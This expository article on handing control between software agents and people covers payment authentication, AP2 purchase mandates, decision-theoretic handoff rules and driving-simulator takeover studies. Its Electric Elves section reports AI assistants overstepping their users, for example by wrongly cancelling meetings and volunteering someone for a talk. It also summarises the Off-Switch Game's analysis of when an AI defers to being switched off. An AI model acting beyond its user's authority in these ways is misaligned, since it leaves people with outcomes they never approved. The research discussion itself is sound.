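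For online payments, the EU's technical standards also tie the authentication to one amount and one payee. The bank must tell the customer both, and a code issued for a £38 payment to the railway becomes invalid if either changes. The directive predates today's agents, but in practice a fingerprint or phone prompt normally needs the account holder, however capable the agent is.

The rule has exemptions. Providers may skip the check for online payments of up to €30, within limits on how many the customer can make in a row, and for repeated payments of the same amount to the same payee. They may also skip it for payees on the customer's trusted list and, if their fraud rates are low enough, for payments of up to €500 that they rate as low-risk. The bank can still ask for authentication when an exemption applies, so an agent can't be sure before checkout whether it will need Mara to authenticate.

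For payments that the seller starts under an earlier agreement, such as a monthly phone bill, the customer normally authenticates when setting up the agreement, and later charges go through without them.

### Signing a purchase in advance

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025 with more than 60 other organisations, extends advance agreement to payments made by agents. It centres on the mandate, a digital record of what the user has authorised. The user signs it with a cryptographic key, so the seller and the bank can check who signed it and whether anyone has altered it since.

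The first version of AP2 distinguishes purchases by whether the buyer is present. If the buyer is present, the seller signs the finished basket with its price, then the buyer reviews and signs it on their own device. Google calls the signed basket a Cart Mandate. A buyer who expects to be away signs an Intent Mandate beforehand. It describes what the buyer wants and when the permission expires, and can restrict the agent to certain sellers or products or require that the purchase be refundable. A separate Payment Mandate shows the card network and the bank that an agent took part and whether the buyer was present.

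For example, on Wednesday Mara might authorise the agent to buy one refundable ticket from Leeds to London, leaving on Friday between 8:00 and 9:00, for at most £40. The mandate expires on Thursday at 18:00. On Thursday at noon, the agent finds a refundable £38 ticket for the 8:40 train and buys it while she is in a meeting. If the fare had been £41, the agent would have had to ask her or not buy the ticket.

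A mandate only helps with choices Mara foresaw. Hers rules out the non-refundable 8:10, but if she had left out the word "refundable", both trains would have met the conditions and her signature would have covered either. Some conditions are also hard for software to check. A seller's computer can compare a price with £40, but it can't reliably judge "a sensible connection". AGNTCY reaches the same conclusion about approvals in A2A, where the goal is written in ordinary prose and no program further down the chain can test an action against it.

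The system also has to record that the agent has used the mandate, or the agent could buy several tickets with a mandate for one. Whoever accepts the mandate has to check whether Mara has withdrawn it, because if she changes her mind on Thursday morning, deleting her own copy won't cancel it.

European payment law also requires an exact amount and payee for online payments. An Intent Mandate for "at most £40" that names no seller has neither, so it doesn't meet this rule by itself. The bank might apply an exemption, or the seller might charge Mara under an earlier agreement. Otherwise the bank will interrupt her meeting at noon on Thursday to ask her to authenticate, which she signed the mandate to avoid. AP2 allows sellers and banks to call the buyer back in this way. A Cart Mandate fits the rule better because it fixes the price and the seller, but the bank still has to accept the buyer's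 signature on it as authentication.

AP2 is voluntary, and a signature under it doesn't override the directive. In November 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the EU's member states provisionally agreed on a regulation to replace much of the directive.

| Mechanism | Status |
|---|---|
| MCP forms and secure pages | Published specification that applications may support; URL mode may still change |
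| A2A pauses | Published specification, in use in some products; what an approval covers is undefined |
| WebMCP user interaction | Draft proposal, with a browser trial |
| Approved credential filling | Feature of individual products |
| Strong customer authentication | Law in the EU, with exemptions |
| AP2 mandates | Industry protocol, voluntary |

### Takeover, secure page or mandate

| | Screen takeover | Separate secure page | Advance mandate |
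|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | The application must stop capturing the screen while the user types | The page's owner receives the secret; the application must keep the page from the model | The user types no secret at the purchase, but the agent can spend within the limits |
| Context to regain | The state of the whole page and what the agent did there | Who is asking, why, and what the step will do | None at the purchase, unless someone calls the user back |
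| User's presence | Needed before the page or code expires | Needed before the request expires, possibly on another device | Needed at signing, and again if the seller or bank asks |

The secure page suits a password or a card number, because Mara can enter either without working out what the agent has done so far. It is weaker at the last step of a purchase, because she can't tell from a page showing only the railway's name and £38 that the agent picked Saturday. In a takeover, she could scroll back and check the date if she thought to. The specifications define what a request must contain but include no tests of whether users understand it.

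The mandate is the only one of these designs meant to avoid waiting for Mara's reply, a delay that can make her lose the fare. But she has to decide on Wednesday what she wants, before she has seen which trains are available. That may be easy for a ticket with a clear price limit. It is harder when she would recognise the right option only when she saw it, as with the toothpaste buyers who had no brand in mind until the agent chose one.

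## Decision models of when to hand over control

Product rules and payment law determine some stops in advance, such as the one for a bank's code, but others require judgement. If Mara's agent isn't sure that it has picked the right date, asking her will take some of her time, but carrying on may end up taking more. The agent can use decision theory to compare the two options. It estimates how each might turn out and how good or bad each result would be, then picks the option with the best average result, known as its expected utility.

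### Act, ask or do nothing

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied this method to LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's Outlook email program. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated from the text how likely they were to want to schedule an appointment or view their calendar. It could then open the calendar and fill in the details, offer to do so, or do nothing.

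The best choice depends on that probability and on how useful each option would be in either case. Horvitz puts usefulness on a scale from 0 to 1. The numbers here are invented:

| | User wants the calendar | User doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Ask | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 0.8 |

If g is the probability that the user wants the calendar, acting has an expected utility of 1.0g + 0.2(1 − g), and the other rows work the same way. Doing nothing scores highest when g is below 0.25, asking when it is between 0.25 and 0.75, and acting when it is above 0.75. Asking scores highest in the middle range because a needless question annoys the user less than an unwanted window does, and a user who wants the calendar gets it only slightly later.

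The thresholds depend on the situation. For example, an unwanted window does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else. If this lowers the window's utility from 0.2 to 0, the upper threshold rises from 0.75 to about 0.81, so LookOut would ask in some cases where it would otherwise have acted. Users could enter their own utilities or set the two thresholds directly.

Horvitz also looked at when to offer help. Data from several users showed that they wanted the calendar later when a message was longer, so LookOut waited longer before offering it. If the user didn't answer its question, it apologised and withdrew. When it couldn't identify a day and time, it opened the calendar at the most relevant week. A browser agent could likewise show the two £38 trains side by side and let Mara choose.

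After a wrong guess by LookOut, the user only had to close a form, which is a much smaller problem than having the wrong train ticket. LookOut's probability estimate also covered only what the user wanted. Mara's agent may have her request exactly right and still click the wrong date, so a handoff rule must also include the chance of a mistake in carrying out the task.

### A rule for handing over a step

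Suppose the agent would get a step wrong with probability p and the user would get it wrong with probability q. An error costs L, and interrupting the user costs c. If the agent continues, the expected loss is pL. If it hands over, the expected loss is qL + c. Handing over is better when

(p − q)L > c

or, solved for the agent's error probability, when p > q + c/L.

As an invented example, let p = 0.15, q = 0.03, L = 20 minutes and c = 1.5 minutes. The handoff avoids 0.12 × 20 = 2.4 minutes of expected loss and takes 1.5 minutes, so it saves 0.9 minutes on average. The agent should hand over this step if its chance of error, p, is above 0.03 + 1.5/20 = 0.105, or 10.5%.

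The threshold depends heavily on how long an error would take to fix. The agent should hand over when its chance of making a mistake exceeds 3.75% if the mistake would take 200 minutes to fix, but only above 33% if it would take 5 minutes. An agent that asks whenever its confidence drops below one fixed level will therefore ask too much about search filters, too little about payments, or both. Uncertainty alone isn't a sufficient reason to hand over either. If Mara would find a confusing page as hard as the agent does, the handoff interrupts her for no benefit.

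A confirmation may do better than a handoff. Suppose Mara needs only 0.3 minutes to check the agent's proposed action and catches 60% of its errors. The confirmation then avoids 0.15 × 0.6 × 20 = 1.8 minutes of loss and saves 1.5 after her time, compared with 0.9 for the handoff. If she catches only 30%, it saves 0.6 and the handoff is better. (This ignores the times she refuses an action that was correct.)

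The rule applies only to steps that the agent can and may perform itself, which leaves out the bank's authentication.

### Waiting for an answer

So far we have assumed that the user answers at once. Suppose answers take 10 minutes on average and follow an exponential distribution, so the chance of an answer in the next minute is the same however long the agent has already waited. If the web session expires 15 minutes after the agent asks, the chance that the user hasn't answered by then is e^(−15/10), or about 22%.

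This can reverse the decision. In the example, carrying on without asking has an expected loss of 3 minutes. The expected loss from asking is 1.5 minutes for the interruption, plus 0.47 for the errors Mara makes when she answers in time, plus 22% of the time lost if the session expires. If restarting the booking takes more than about 4.6 minutes, the agent does better not to ask. It could also ask, wait until just before the session expires, and take the step itself if Mara hasn't answered. That brings the expected loss to about 2.6 minutes, which is better than carrying on immediately.

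Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, call a plan for passing a decision between agent and human a transfer-of-control strategy. They write "H(5)A" for a strategy in which the agent gives the human five minutes to decide and then decides itself. A strategy can also include a step, written D, that gives more time for the decision, such as postponing a meeting. Comparing strategies requires estimates of how good each party's decision is likely to be, how likely an answer is at each moment, and how much harm is done by waiting and by the D step. For each moment, they subtract the harm of having waited that long from the value of the decision and multiply the result by the probability of an answer then. They add up these products to score the strategy.

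From this they derive that the agent should take control back once the expected cost of further waiting exceeds the advantage of the user's decision over its own. If waiting costs rise at a steady rate and the chance of an answer stays constant, an agent that was right to start waiting should keep waiting, because the expected cost and benefit are the same each minute. A web session that expires in the fifteenth minute breaks the first condition, because the cost of waiting jumps at that point.

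Extra waiting time helps most when the user is neither very likely nor very unlikely to answer. If the railway's site lets the agent extend the session by another 15 minutes, the chance of no answer falls from 22% to 5%. The extension hardly matters if Mara nearly always answers within a minute, and it doesn't help at all if she is asleep.

### What happened in Electric Elves

The strategies grew out of a failure in Electric Elves, a system at the University of Southern California that Scerri and colleagues worked on. It gave each member of a research group a software assistant called Friday. One of Friday's jobs was to work out whether its user would get to a meeting on time and, if not, to tell the other attendees or postpone the meeting.

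In the first version, Friday learned from the user's earlier answers what to do and when to ask. When it asked, it waited indefinitely for an answer and left the other people in the meeting without news. The researchers then added a five-minute limit, after which Friday acted by itself. One Friday reached the limit and wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. Another cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had overgeneralised from its training examples. Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation he didn't want to give.

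Another Friday postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. It applied its learned rule correctly each time but didn't account for the combined nuisance of the delays. The simple handoff rule has a similar weakness when an agent applies it one step at a time. If a booking has ten steps and the agent has a 5% chance of getting each one wrong, no step reaches the 10.5% threshold. Yet if the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is about 40%. A single review before payment could catch several errors, if they could still be corrected then.

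The second version of Friday used a Markov decision process. This method describes a task as a set of situations, the actions possible in each, the probabilities of what follows each action, and a reward or penalty for each result. It then calculates the best action in every situation. Friday could now plan ahead and choose one long postponement over many short ones. The researchers also made a fourth postponement of the same meeting effectively impossible.

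The best strategy depended on where the user was. At a workstation, people took five minutes to answer on average, and on a handheld device they took an hour. Scerri and colleagues calculated these utilities from their own estimates of the costs:

| Strategy | Small meeting, user in the office | Large meeting, user away from the department |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 14.8 | 14.6 |
| Ask and wait indefinitely | −277 | −2 × 10¹⁷ |
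| Ask, then act | 41.9 | 14.6 |
| Ask, buy time, then act | 42.05 | 7.7 |

The enormous negative number comes from assuming that the penalty for waiting grows exponentially, so the ranking means more than the size of the gaps. Asking first is clearly worthwhile when the user is in the office, but no better than acting at once when the user is away and a roomful of people is waiting.

Mara's location also matters. Suppose she spends half her time at her desk, where she takes 2 minutes on average to answer, and half in meetings, where she takes 18. Her overall average is still 10 minutes, and 22% of requests still expire unanswered after 15 minutes. But she misses fewer than one in a thousand requests at her desk and 43% in meetings. An agent that uses only the overall average will handle both situations badly.

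Ten people used Electric Elves heavily from June to December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, Friday made at least half of the postponements without being told to. The second version never repeated the first version's serious mistakes, and its remaining mistakes were mostly requests that came a few minutes too early. Users could also set rules in advance that overrode the calculation. Some forbade Friday to move meetings to lunchtime, and others required it to ask them in certain situations.

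Some users began arriving a minute or two early in case Friday treated them as late and postponed the meeting. The evidence for the system's success is weaker than the length of the deployment suggests, because its designers were among the users and there was no comparison group. The first version's failures are still instructive, because acting autonomously after a fixed time limit is an obvious design for a browser agent.

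### When the transfer itself can fail

An agent may also be unable to continue alone if the user doesn't respond. Wray, Pineda and Zilberstein (2016), in *Hierarchical Approach to Transfer of Control in Semi-Autonomous Systems*, built a planning model for this problem. Their main example is a car that can drive itself on some roads but needs a human driver on the others.

In the model, each situation includes who is in control, and each action specifies who should be in control next. The agent can only attempt a transfer, because the person may be distracted or have too little time to take over. A separate function gives the probability that the transfer succeeds. If it fails, the agent is still in control, but the car has kept moving and may be about to enter a road the agent can't drive on.

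Wray and colleagues call a situation "live" if whoever is in control is able to act in it. A plan is "strong" if it guarantees the system stays in live situations, and "weak" if it doesn't. For Mara's agent, a payment page that requires her card number is not live while the agent has control. Suppose pressing Reserve holds a seat for ten minutes and leads straight to that page. If the agent plans to press Reserve and then look for Mara, its plan is weak. It would be better to contact her first and press Reserve only after she replies. She could still walk away, so the plan isn't strong without a safe way out.

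Wray and colleagues model the transfer of control as a small, separate planning problem. The agent chooses which message to send based on the time left, the last message it sent and what its sensors suggest, perhaps wrongly, that the person is doing. It has to get the person's attention without annoying them too much. It can also abort, which the model assumes is always safe because the car can pull over. A browser agent can leave a ticket in the basket, at the risk of losing the fare, but it has no equally safe place to stop between submitting a payment and receiving the site's reply.

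In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Cooperative Control and Adjustable Autonomy*, Mouaddib, Zilberstein and colleagues separate requesting a person's attention from transferring control, and plan the timing of both. An agent could use the request to warn Mara that it will need her card in about five minutes. *Abstractions in Reasoning for Long-Term Autonomy* (Wray, 2019) extends the approach to different levels of assistance, including approval and direct control. Within the same plan, an agent could then ask her to confirm one step and hand over control for another.

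Wray and colleagues tested the driving model on road maps of 10 cities and report that combining human and autonomous driving improved the routes. A map can show which roads need a human, but not how likely a real driver is to respond to the car's messages. The guarantee of a strong plan depends on an accurate estimate of that probability.

### Why an agent unsure of the goal should ask

These models give the agent a reason to ask when the user is better at a step. Assistance games add a reason that applies even when the agent could carry out the step perfectly. In an assistance game, the agent tries to do what is best for a person without knowing exactly what that is, and it treats the person's choices as evidence of what is best.

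*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) analyses a simple case in which a robot can take an action, switch itself off, or announce the action and let a human decide whether to allow it or switch the robot off. Announcing the action amounts to asking for confirmation. The robot doesn't know how much the action is worth to the human, but switching off is worth zero.

Suppose Mara's agent is considering the non-refundable ticket for the 8:10 train. The agent estimates a 70% chance that buying it is worth 10 minutes to her, because the train is direct, and a 30% chance that buying it leaves her 20 minutes worse off, because her plans may change. Buying without asking is therefore worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 minute on average. If the agent asks and Mara chooses correctly, she approves the ticket only when it suits her. Asking is then worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 minutes on average, 6 more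 than buying without asking.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always chooses correctly, asking is never worse than acting or switching off, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action might turn out either good or bad. The advantage grows as the robot becomes less certain. But their game doesn't account for the human's time. If Mara's agent were 95% sure that she would want the 8:10, asking would gain only 1 minute, less than the 1.5 minutes lost to the interruption.

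The result also depends on how well the human chooses. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where a big red off switch would be a bad idea. In Mara's case, with the agent back at 70%, suppose she makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether or not the ticket suits her. Asking her is then worth 7 − 13e minutes before subtracting the cost of the interruption. After subtracting it, asking is no longer worthwhile if she errs more than about 35% of the time.

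In analyzing imperfect humans, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. This fits someone who thinks harder about important decisions, but not a user who presses Approve every time without reading. Her answer contains no information about what she wants, so asking her has the same result as acting without asking, except that it takes longer. The paper makes the general point that if the human's choice doesn't depend on the value of the action, the robot can do at least as well by choosing for itself.

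*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) spells out another assumption, that the human knows what the action is worth. Mara knows whether her plans might change, but she can't use that knowledge if the agent asks "Buy the 8:10 for £38?" without mentioning that the ticket is non-refundable.

### Whether the estimates can be trusted

The rule needs calibrated error estimates. If an agent is calibrated, about 15% of the steps it gives a 15% chance of error do go wrong. In the worked example, an agent that estimates 5% when the true figure is 15% carries on and loses the 0.9 minutes that a handoff would have saved. The estimate can be further off when the agent doesn't realise there is a decision to make. The browser agent in the *Morae* study often made choices that users had left open, and a threshold won't trigger a handoff if the agent's estimate for such a step is close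 to zero.

An agent can improve its estimates with experience. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020) describe a "competence-aware system" that learns from human feedback how well it performs at different levels of autonomy and adjusts how much it does alone, taking the burden of human help into account. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy*, from the same year, points out that such systems have trouble when their description of a situation leaves out a feature that matters. Suppose an agent gets 3% of ordinary checkouts wrong and 27% of those with a pop-up calendar, but doesn't record whether a checkout has one. If the two kinds are equally common, it learns an error rate of 15% and hands over every checkout. Mara is no more accurate than the agent on the ordinary ones, so handing those over wastes her time.

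User feedback is also incomplete because it includes only the mistakes users notice. Models that learn from recorded sessions to predict when a user will step in have the same problem.

The costs are also uncertain. Experiments have measured some of the effects of interrupting people's work, but c depends on what Mara is doing at that moment, which the agent may not know. L is even harder to estimate when the loss isn't mainly time, as when a medication reminder has the wrong date. Rough estimates may be enough in some cases. When Scerri and colleagues varied the costs in Friday's calculation, small changes around their chosen values had little effect on Friday's behaviour. Elsewhere in the range, small changes in the value of holding a meeting without the user changed its behaviour sharply.

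The most doubtful assumption for handoffs is that the user performs as well just after taking over as at any other time. Friday's designers assumed that any answer a user gave was correct. In the basic model of Wray and colleagues, a person's performance depends on the situation and the action, but not on how recently they took control, unless the designer adds that to the description of the situation.

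In the worked example, q = 0.03 might be right for Mara if she had filled in the form herself. If the agent hands her a half-finished page while she is thinking about her report, q could be 0.10. The handoff would avoid only 0.05 × 20 = 1 minute of expected loss but take 1.5 minutes, so the agent should carry on. The break-even point is q = 0.075. A summary that lowered q from 0.10 to 0.03 would save 1.4 minutes per handoff, minus the time she spent reading it.

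## Driving-simulator experiments on takeover requests

Driving researchers have spent more than a decade testing how well people perform just after they take control, because some automated cars require a driver who is reading or watching a film to take the wheel within seconds. Their experiments measure how soon drivers act and how well they then steer and brake. Drivers who act quickly often don't steer and brake well.

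### The car and the standard experiment

SAE International, an engineering organisation, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 (none) to 5 (the car drives itself everywhere). At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road throughout. At Level 3, called conditionally automated driving, the driver may look away from the road and do something else but must be able to take over driving at short notice. At Level 4, the car can bring itself to a safe stop if nobody responds.

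Researchers mostly study these takeovers in simulators with a car seat, wheel and pedals in front of large screens. The experiment in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, from Delft University of Technology, is typical. Fifty-seven drivers sat in a simulated car that drove itself along a two-lane motorway at 100 km/h while they did a memory task, pressing a button when a blue box on a screen returned to an earlier position. After 30 to 60 seconds, three beeps and a text message told them to take over because there was a crash seven seconds, or about 190 metres, ahead. They had to take control, change lanes to pass the crash and then give control back to the car. Each driver did this nine times, with varying traffic and three levels of difficulty in the memory task.

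Researchers usually measure takeover time up to the driver's first deliberate input, defined as turning the wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. Some studies stop measuring earlier, when the driver's hands are back on the wheel. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, the systematic review of this research, excludes those studies. People take about the same time to grab the wheel across situations, so that time is a poor measure of whether they have understood what is happening.

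Researchers agree much less on how to measure the quality of a takeover. The review found 38 indicators in use, including how hard the driver braked, how close the car came to the obstacle and how safe the driver felt. Two experiments can reach opposite conclusions about the same design simply because they use different indicators.

### How long drivers take

The review covers 100 articles published since 2010. For typical takeover times, it draws on *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (2019), a meta-analysis in which Zhang, de Winter and colleagues collected 520 values from 129 studies. The mean was 2.72 seconds, with a range of 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

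Each of the 520 values behind that range is the average for one group of drivers in one experimental condition, though later papers often quote the range as if it described individual takeovers. Ayoub, Du and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving*, reused the data and found that only one average exceeded 8.7 seconds, which they dropped as an outlier. The range therefore exaggerates how much the averages differ, and it gives very little information about the slowest individuals. Most drivers respond in a few seconds but some take much longer, so a car that allows just enough time for the average driver will not allow enough for the slower ones.

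Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent and when they had already done a takeover in the same experiment. They took longer if they had been holding a device, which they first had to put down, or if their other task required them to look at something. Ayoub and colleagues report from earlier work that listening tasks made little difference compared with having no other task. Mental effort slowed steering but not braking in some experiments, and had no effect on takeover time in others.

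The review lists 23 factors and divides them into those that make the situation more demanding and those that make the driver less capable. Traffic has one of the clearest effects. In a 2016 experiment by Körber and colleagues, young drivers with no other task needed 2.58 seconds to take over on a nearly empty road and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. A phone conversation added at most 0.4 seconds at any traffic level. The results for age conflict. In another experiment, older people who had been reading took 4.33 seconds, compared with 3.61 for younger ones, but Körber and colleagues found no difference between age groups.

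Drivers also take longer to take over when they have a larger time budget. According to two meta-analyses that Ayoub and colleagues cite, each extra second in the budget adds 0.2 to 0.3 seconds to takeover time, which leaves most of that second for the manoeuvre.

### Getting the driver's attention

Drivers take over faster when a request reaches them through two senses rather than one. In an experiment by Yoon and colleagues (2019), drivers watching a video took control 2.42 seconds after a visual request and 1.97 seconds after a request that combined a visual signal with a sound. During a phone conversation, the times were 2.56 and 2.11 seconds. Adding vibration to the other two signals did not clearly shorten the times further.

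The location of a visual warning also matters. Gomaa, Engel and colleagues (2025), in *Your Interface, Your Control*, showed 29 drivers warnings either on the windscreen in their line of sight or on a tablet to the right of the steering wheel. The drivers were typing city names or searching for shapes on another tablet, and they had seven seconds to take over before the car reached a hazard such as a crash or a roadblock. If they didn't, the simulated car stopped by itself.

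Mean reaction time was 2.59 seconds with the windscreen and 2.78 with the mounted tablet, but these averages exclude missed requests, and drivers missed 15 on the tablet and only 3 on the windscreen. When Gomaa and colleagues counted each missed request as taking the full seven seconds, the gap grew from 0.19 to 0.62 seconds. Excluding missed requests makes any design that people sometimes fail to notice look faster than it is.

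Gomaa and colleagues found that drivers in the more demanding driving environment reacted slightly sooner to the lower screen, but the difference was not statistically significant. They nevertheless recommend the lower screen for critical situations, saying that it gives faster reactions.

### Faster responses, worse driving

In *"Take Over!"*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) compared two time budgets for drivers travelling at 120 km/h towards an obstacle. Drivers given five seconds took over after 2.10 seconds on average, and those given seven took over after 2.89. The drivers with less time decided sooner but drove worse, relying more on the brake and checking less around the car before changing lanes. Judging the two designs by takeover time alone would therefore have favoured the budget that led to worse driving.

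With the longer time budget, drivers spent 0.8 seconds more looking before their first input and still had 4.1 seconds left to get around the obstacle, compared with 2.9 seconds with the shorter one.

A driver can turn the wheel long before they know what is around the car. In *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) measured how long that knowledge takes to form. They showed 34 people animated clips of a three-lane road, 1 to 20 seconds long, then asked them to place the other cars on a map and say how fast each was going relative to their own. Placements improved with longer clips up to about 7 to 12 seconds, while estimates of relative speed were still improving at 20 seconds. Before a lane change, relative speed may matter more than position, since a car some way behind in the next lane is harmless unless it is approaching fast.

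In Merat, Jamson and colleagues' *Transition to Manual* (2014), drivers in a simulator resumed control while the car was moving and needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily. This was true whether the automation switched off at regular intervals or because the driver had looked away from the road for too long. With regular intervals, though, drivers steered more steadily after the first ten seconds or so, and their eyes settled on the road sooner.

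These experiments used different tasks, so their timings can't be combined into a single timetable. But drivers in one study made their first input after two or three seconds, well before drivers in the other two reliably understood the traffic or had stable control. In the handoff rule, the person's chance of error, q, starts high and falls over the following half minute.

Measures of safety can also mislead. Many studies record the minimum time to collision, the shortest time in which the car would have hit the obstacle if it had kept its current speed. A driver can get a longer, seemingly safer minimum by braking abruptly, but *Multidimensional Assessment* points out that this endangers the vehicles behind, which the measure leaves out.

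### How much time to give

Experimenters most often give drivers seven seconds to take over. The review compares 11 experiments that recommended a time budget, and their recommendations range from 5 to 15 seconds. The table shows six of these experiments: the one by Gold and colleagues and later ones by Clark and Feng, Dogan and colleagues, Huang and Pitts, Shahini and colleagues, and Wu and colleagues.

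| Experiment | Budgets tested (seconds) | Mean takeover time (seconds) | Budget recommended (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold and colleagues (2013) | 5, 7 | 2.10, 2.89 | At least 7 |
| Clark and Feng (2017) | 4.5, 7.5 | 2.07, 1.91 | 7.5 |
| Dogan and colleagues (2021) | 4, 8 | 2.28, 2.80 | 8 |
| Huang and Pitts (2022) | 4, 7 | 1.75, 1.79 | 7 |
| Shahini and colleagues (2023) | 5, 8, 10 | 2.05, 2.45, 2.60 | At least 8 |
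| Wu and colleagues (2024) | 3, 7, 11, 15 | 2.07, 2.98, 3.47, 3.08 | 15 |

Nine of the 11 experiments compared two or more time budgets, and in six of those nine, the recommended budget was the longest one tested. They are good evidence that four or five seconds is too short, but they can't show how much time is enough, because most of them didn't test anything longer than the budget that worked best.

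The review proposes that outcomes improve as the time budget grows, reach a peak and then slowly decline. There is plenty of evidence for the improvement but much less for the decline. Wan and Wu (2018) tested budgets from 3 to 60 seconds and considered 10 acceptable because safety hardly improved beyond that, which suggests a plateau rather than a decline. Huang and Pitts suggest that drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. However, Yin and Pan (2020) found that older drivers preferred 45 seconds to 15. The review draws its curve without numbers and calls for experiments to measure it.

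In a recent second study, Gomaa and colleagues extended the range by giving drivers time budgets of 4, 8 and 12 seconds. They analysed data from 37 drivers. A countdown showed the time left before the car stopped driving itself, and this time there was no hazard on the road. The drivers were searching for shapes on a screen or watching for red dots in the simulator. After each takeover, they drove for 40 to 60 seconds through either quiet countryside or a busy town, with a 70 km/h limit in both.

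Drivers given 4, 8 or 12 seconds to take control did so with an average of 1.3, 4.6 and 8.3 seconds left, respectively, so their reaction times were roughly 2.7, 3.4 and 3.7 seconds. Tripling the available time made them only about a second slower. They felt more time pressure with 4 seconds than with 12.

The time budget made no significant difference to where drivers looked, how well they kept to the speed limit or how they moved the steering wheel. Gomaa and colleagues conclude that drivers kept their lane better with longer budgets in the busy town, and they recommend 12 seconds there and 8 in the countryside. Their statistical tests don't support either claim. In the tests that included both factors, the effect of the budget didn't depend significantly on the surroundings. The recommendation may be sensible, but it rests on drivers' reports of time pressure and on the town being harder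 to drive in whatever the budget.

The lack of an effect doesn't prove that budgets are unimportant either. Drivers had nothing to avoid, so those who took over too soon had no chance to make a dangerous mistake. Averages over 40 seconds or more of driving can also hide a few bad seconds at the start, which are the ones that matter when there is a crash ahead.

### What predicts a quick response and a smooth one

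If speed and quality differ, they may have different causes. The Delft experiment compared two possible causes, situation awareness and spare capacity. Spare capacity is the difference between what drivers feel able to handle and what the task demands. A driver may see exactly what is happening on the road and still have little capacity left to deal with it.

The researchers estimated both factors from eye movements and from questionnaires after each takeover. They built statistical models to predict ten outcomes across 466 takeovers, starting with facts about the driver, such as age, experience and driving style. The table shows how much adding either factor reduced the typical prediction error.

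| Outcome | Adding situation awareness | Adding spare capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Time to press the takeover button | 9.2% | 2.8%* |
| Time to look back at the road | 9.7% | 1.2%* |
| Takeover time | 5.6% | 11.8% |
| Perceived risk | 13.0% | 25.9% |
| Satisfaction with own performance | 16.3% | 37.1% |
| Largest steering angle | 3.4%* | 10.0% |
| Hardest acceleration | 0.7%* | 13.9% |
| Hardest braking | 2.6%* | 13.1% |

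\* Not statistically significant.

Situation awareness helped predict the near-reflexive actions of pressing a button and looking up. Spare capacity was the better predictor of the later, more deliberate parts of the takeover, and drivers with less spare capacity steered and braked more abruptly. Neither factor improved predictions of minimum time to collision or of whether drivers thought they had enough time, which both depended mostly on the individual driver. For example, people who trusted automation less tended to find seven seconds too short.

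The pattern is more convincing for steering and braking than for satisfaction, because drivers rated their own capability and their satisfaction at the same time, after the takeover. Someone who has just swerved across the road will probably rate both low, so the 37.1% partly reflects the similarity of the two questions. The experiment also can't show that spare capacity causes smoother driving, since the researchers didn't vary it independently of the traffic and the memory task.

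Eye movements are hard to interpret because a glance at the mirror can mean either that a driver is being careful or that they can't work out whether it is safe to move. In the Delft data, drivers who looked at the side mirrors more often and for longer tended to take over later and brake harder, and the researchers read this as a sign that the drivers were struggling. Gold and colleagues, by contrast, treated checks around the car as part of a good takeover.

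### Budgets that adapt to the driver

Because takeover times vary so much, a car could adjust the time budget it gives the driver. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) proposes a budget equal to the takeover time the system predicts for this driver in this situation, plus a buffer for completing the manoeuvre. (Kexin Liang is a transport researcher at Delft, not the Liang who studied computer-use agents.) The same three researchers wrote the systematic review, which also argues for adaptive budgets, so the two papers are not independent support for the idea.

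Suppose the system predicts that a driver listening to the radio on an empty road will need 2.5 seconds to take over, and that one holding a phone in heavy traffic will need 4 seconds. With a buffer of 5.5 seconds, it would warn the first driver 8 seconds ahead and the second 9.5 seconds ahead. At 100 km/h, the car would have to recognise the problem from about 220 and 260 metres away, respectively. The car can give a driver more time only when it can detect its own limit early enough.

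Liang and colleagues use data from what appears to be the same 57-driver experiment, first looking at cases where every driver had seven seconds to take over. Heavier traffic worsened all six outcomes: drivers felt more rushed and less satisfied, saw more risk, came closer to a collision, and braked and steered harder. A more difficult memory task made drivers less satisfied and more worried and reduced the minimum time to collision, but it had no significant effect on braking or steering.

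They then report that safety and comfort were best with a buffer of about 5 to 6 seconds, meaning the time left in the budget after the driver took over. Because the budget was always seven seconds, these drivers had taken over within 1 to 2 seconds. The finding may only be that drivers who respond quickly also drive well. It doesn't show that a driver who needs 4 seconds would do equally well with a budget of 9 or 10.

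This result can be reconciled with Gold and colleagues' finding that drivers who took over sooner did worse. Their study compared people with different time budgets, and those with less time acted sooner because they were under pressure. In Delft, everybody had the same seven seconds, so those who acted sooner may have been more capable or in an easier situation. A short takeover time can therefore be a sign of either haste or readiness.

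Drivers in Delft also said how many seconds they would have liked to add to or remove from the buffer. Their preferred buffers stayed fairly stable across traffic levels and memory tasks, which would make an adaptive system simpler to build. An earlier experiment by Li and colleagues did vary the buffer, from 3 to 6 seconds, and drivers preferred 4 seconds.

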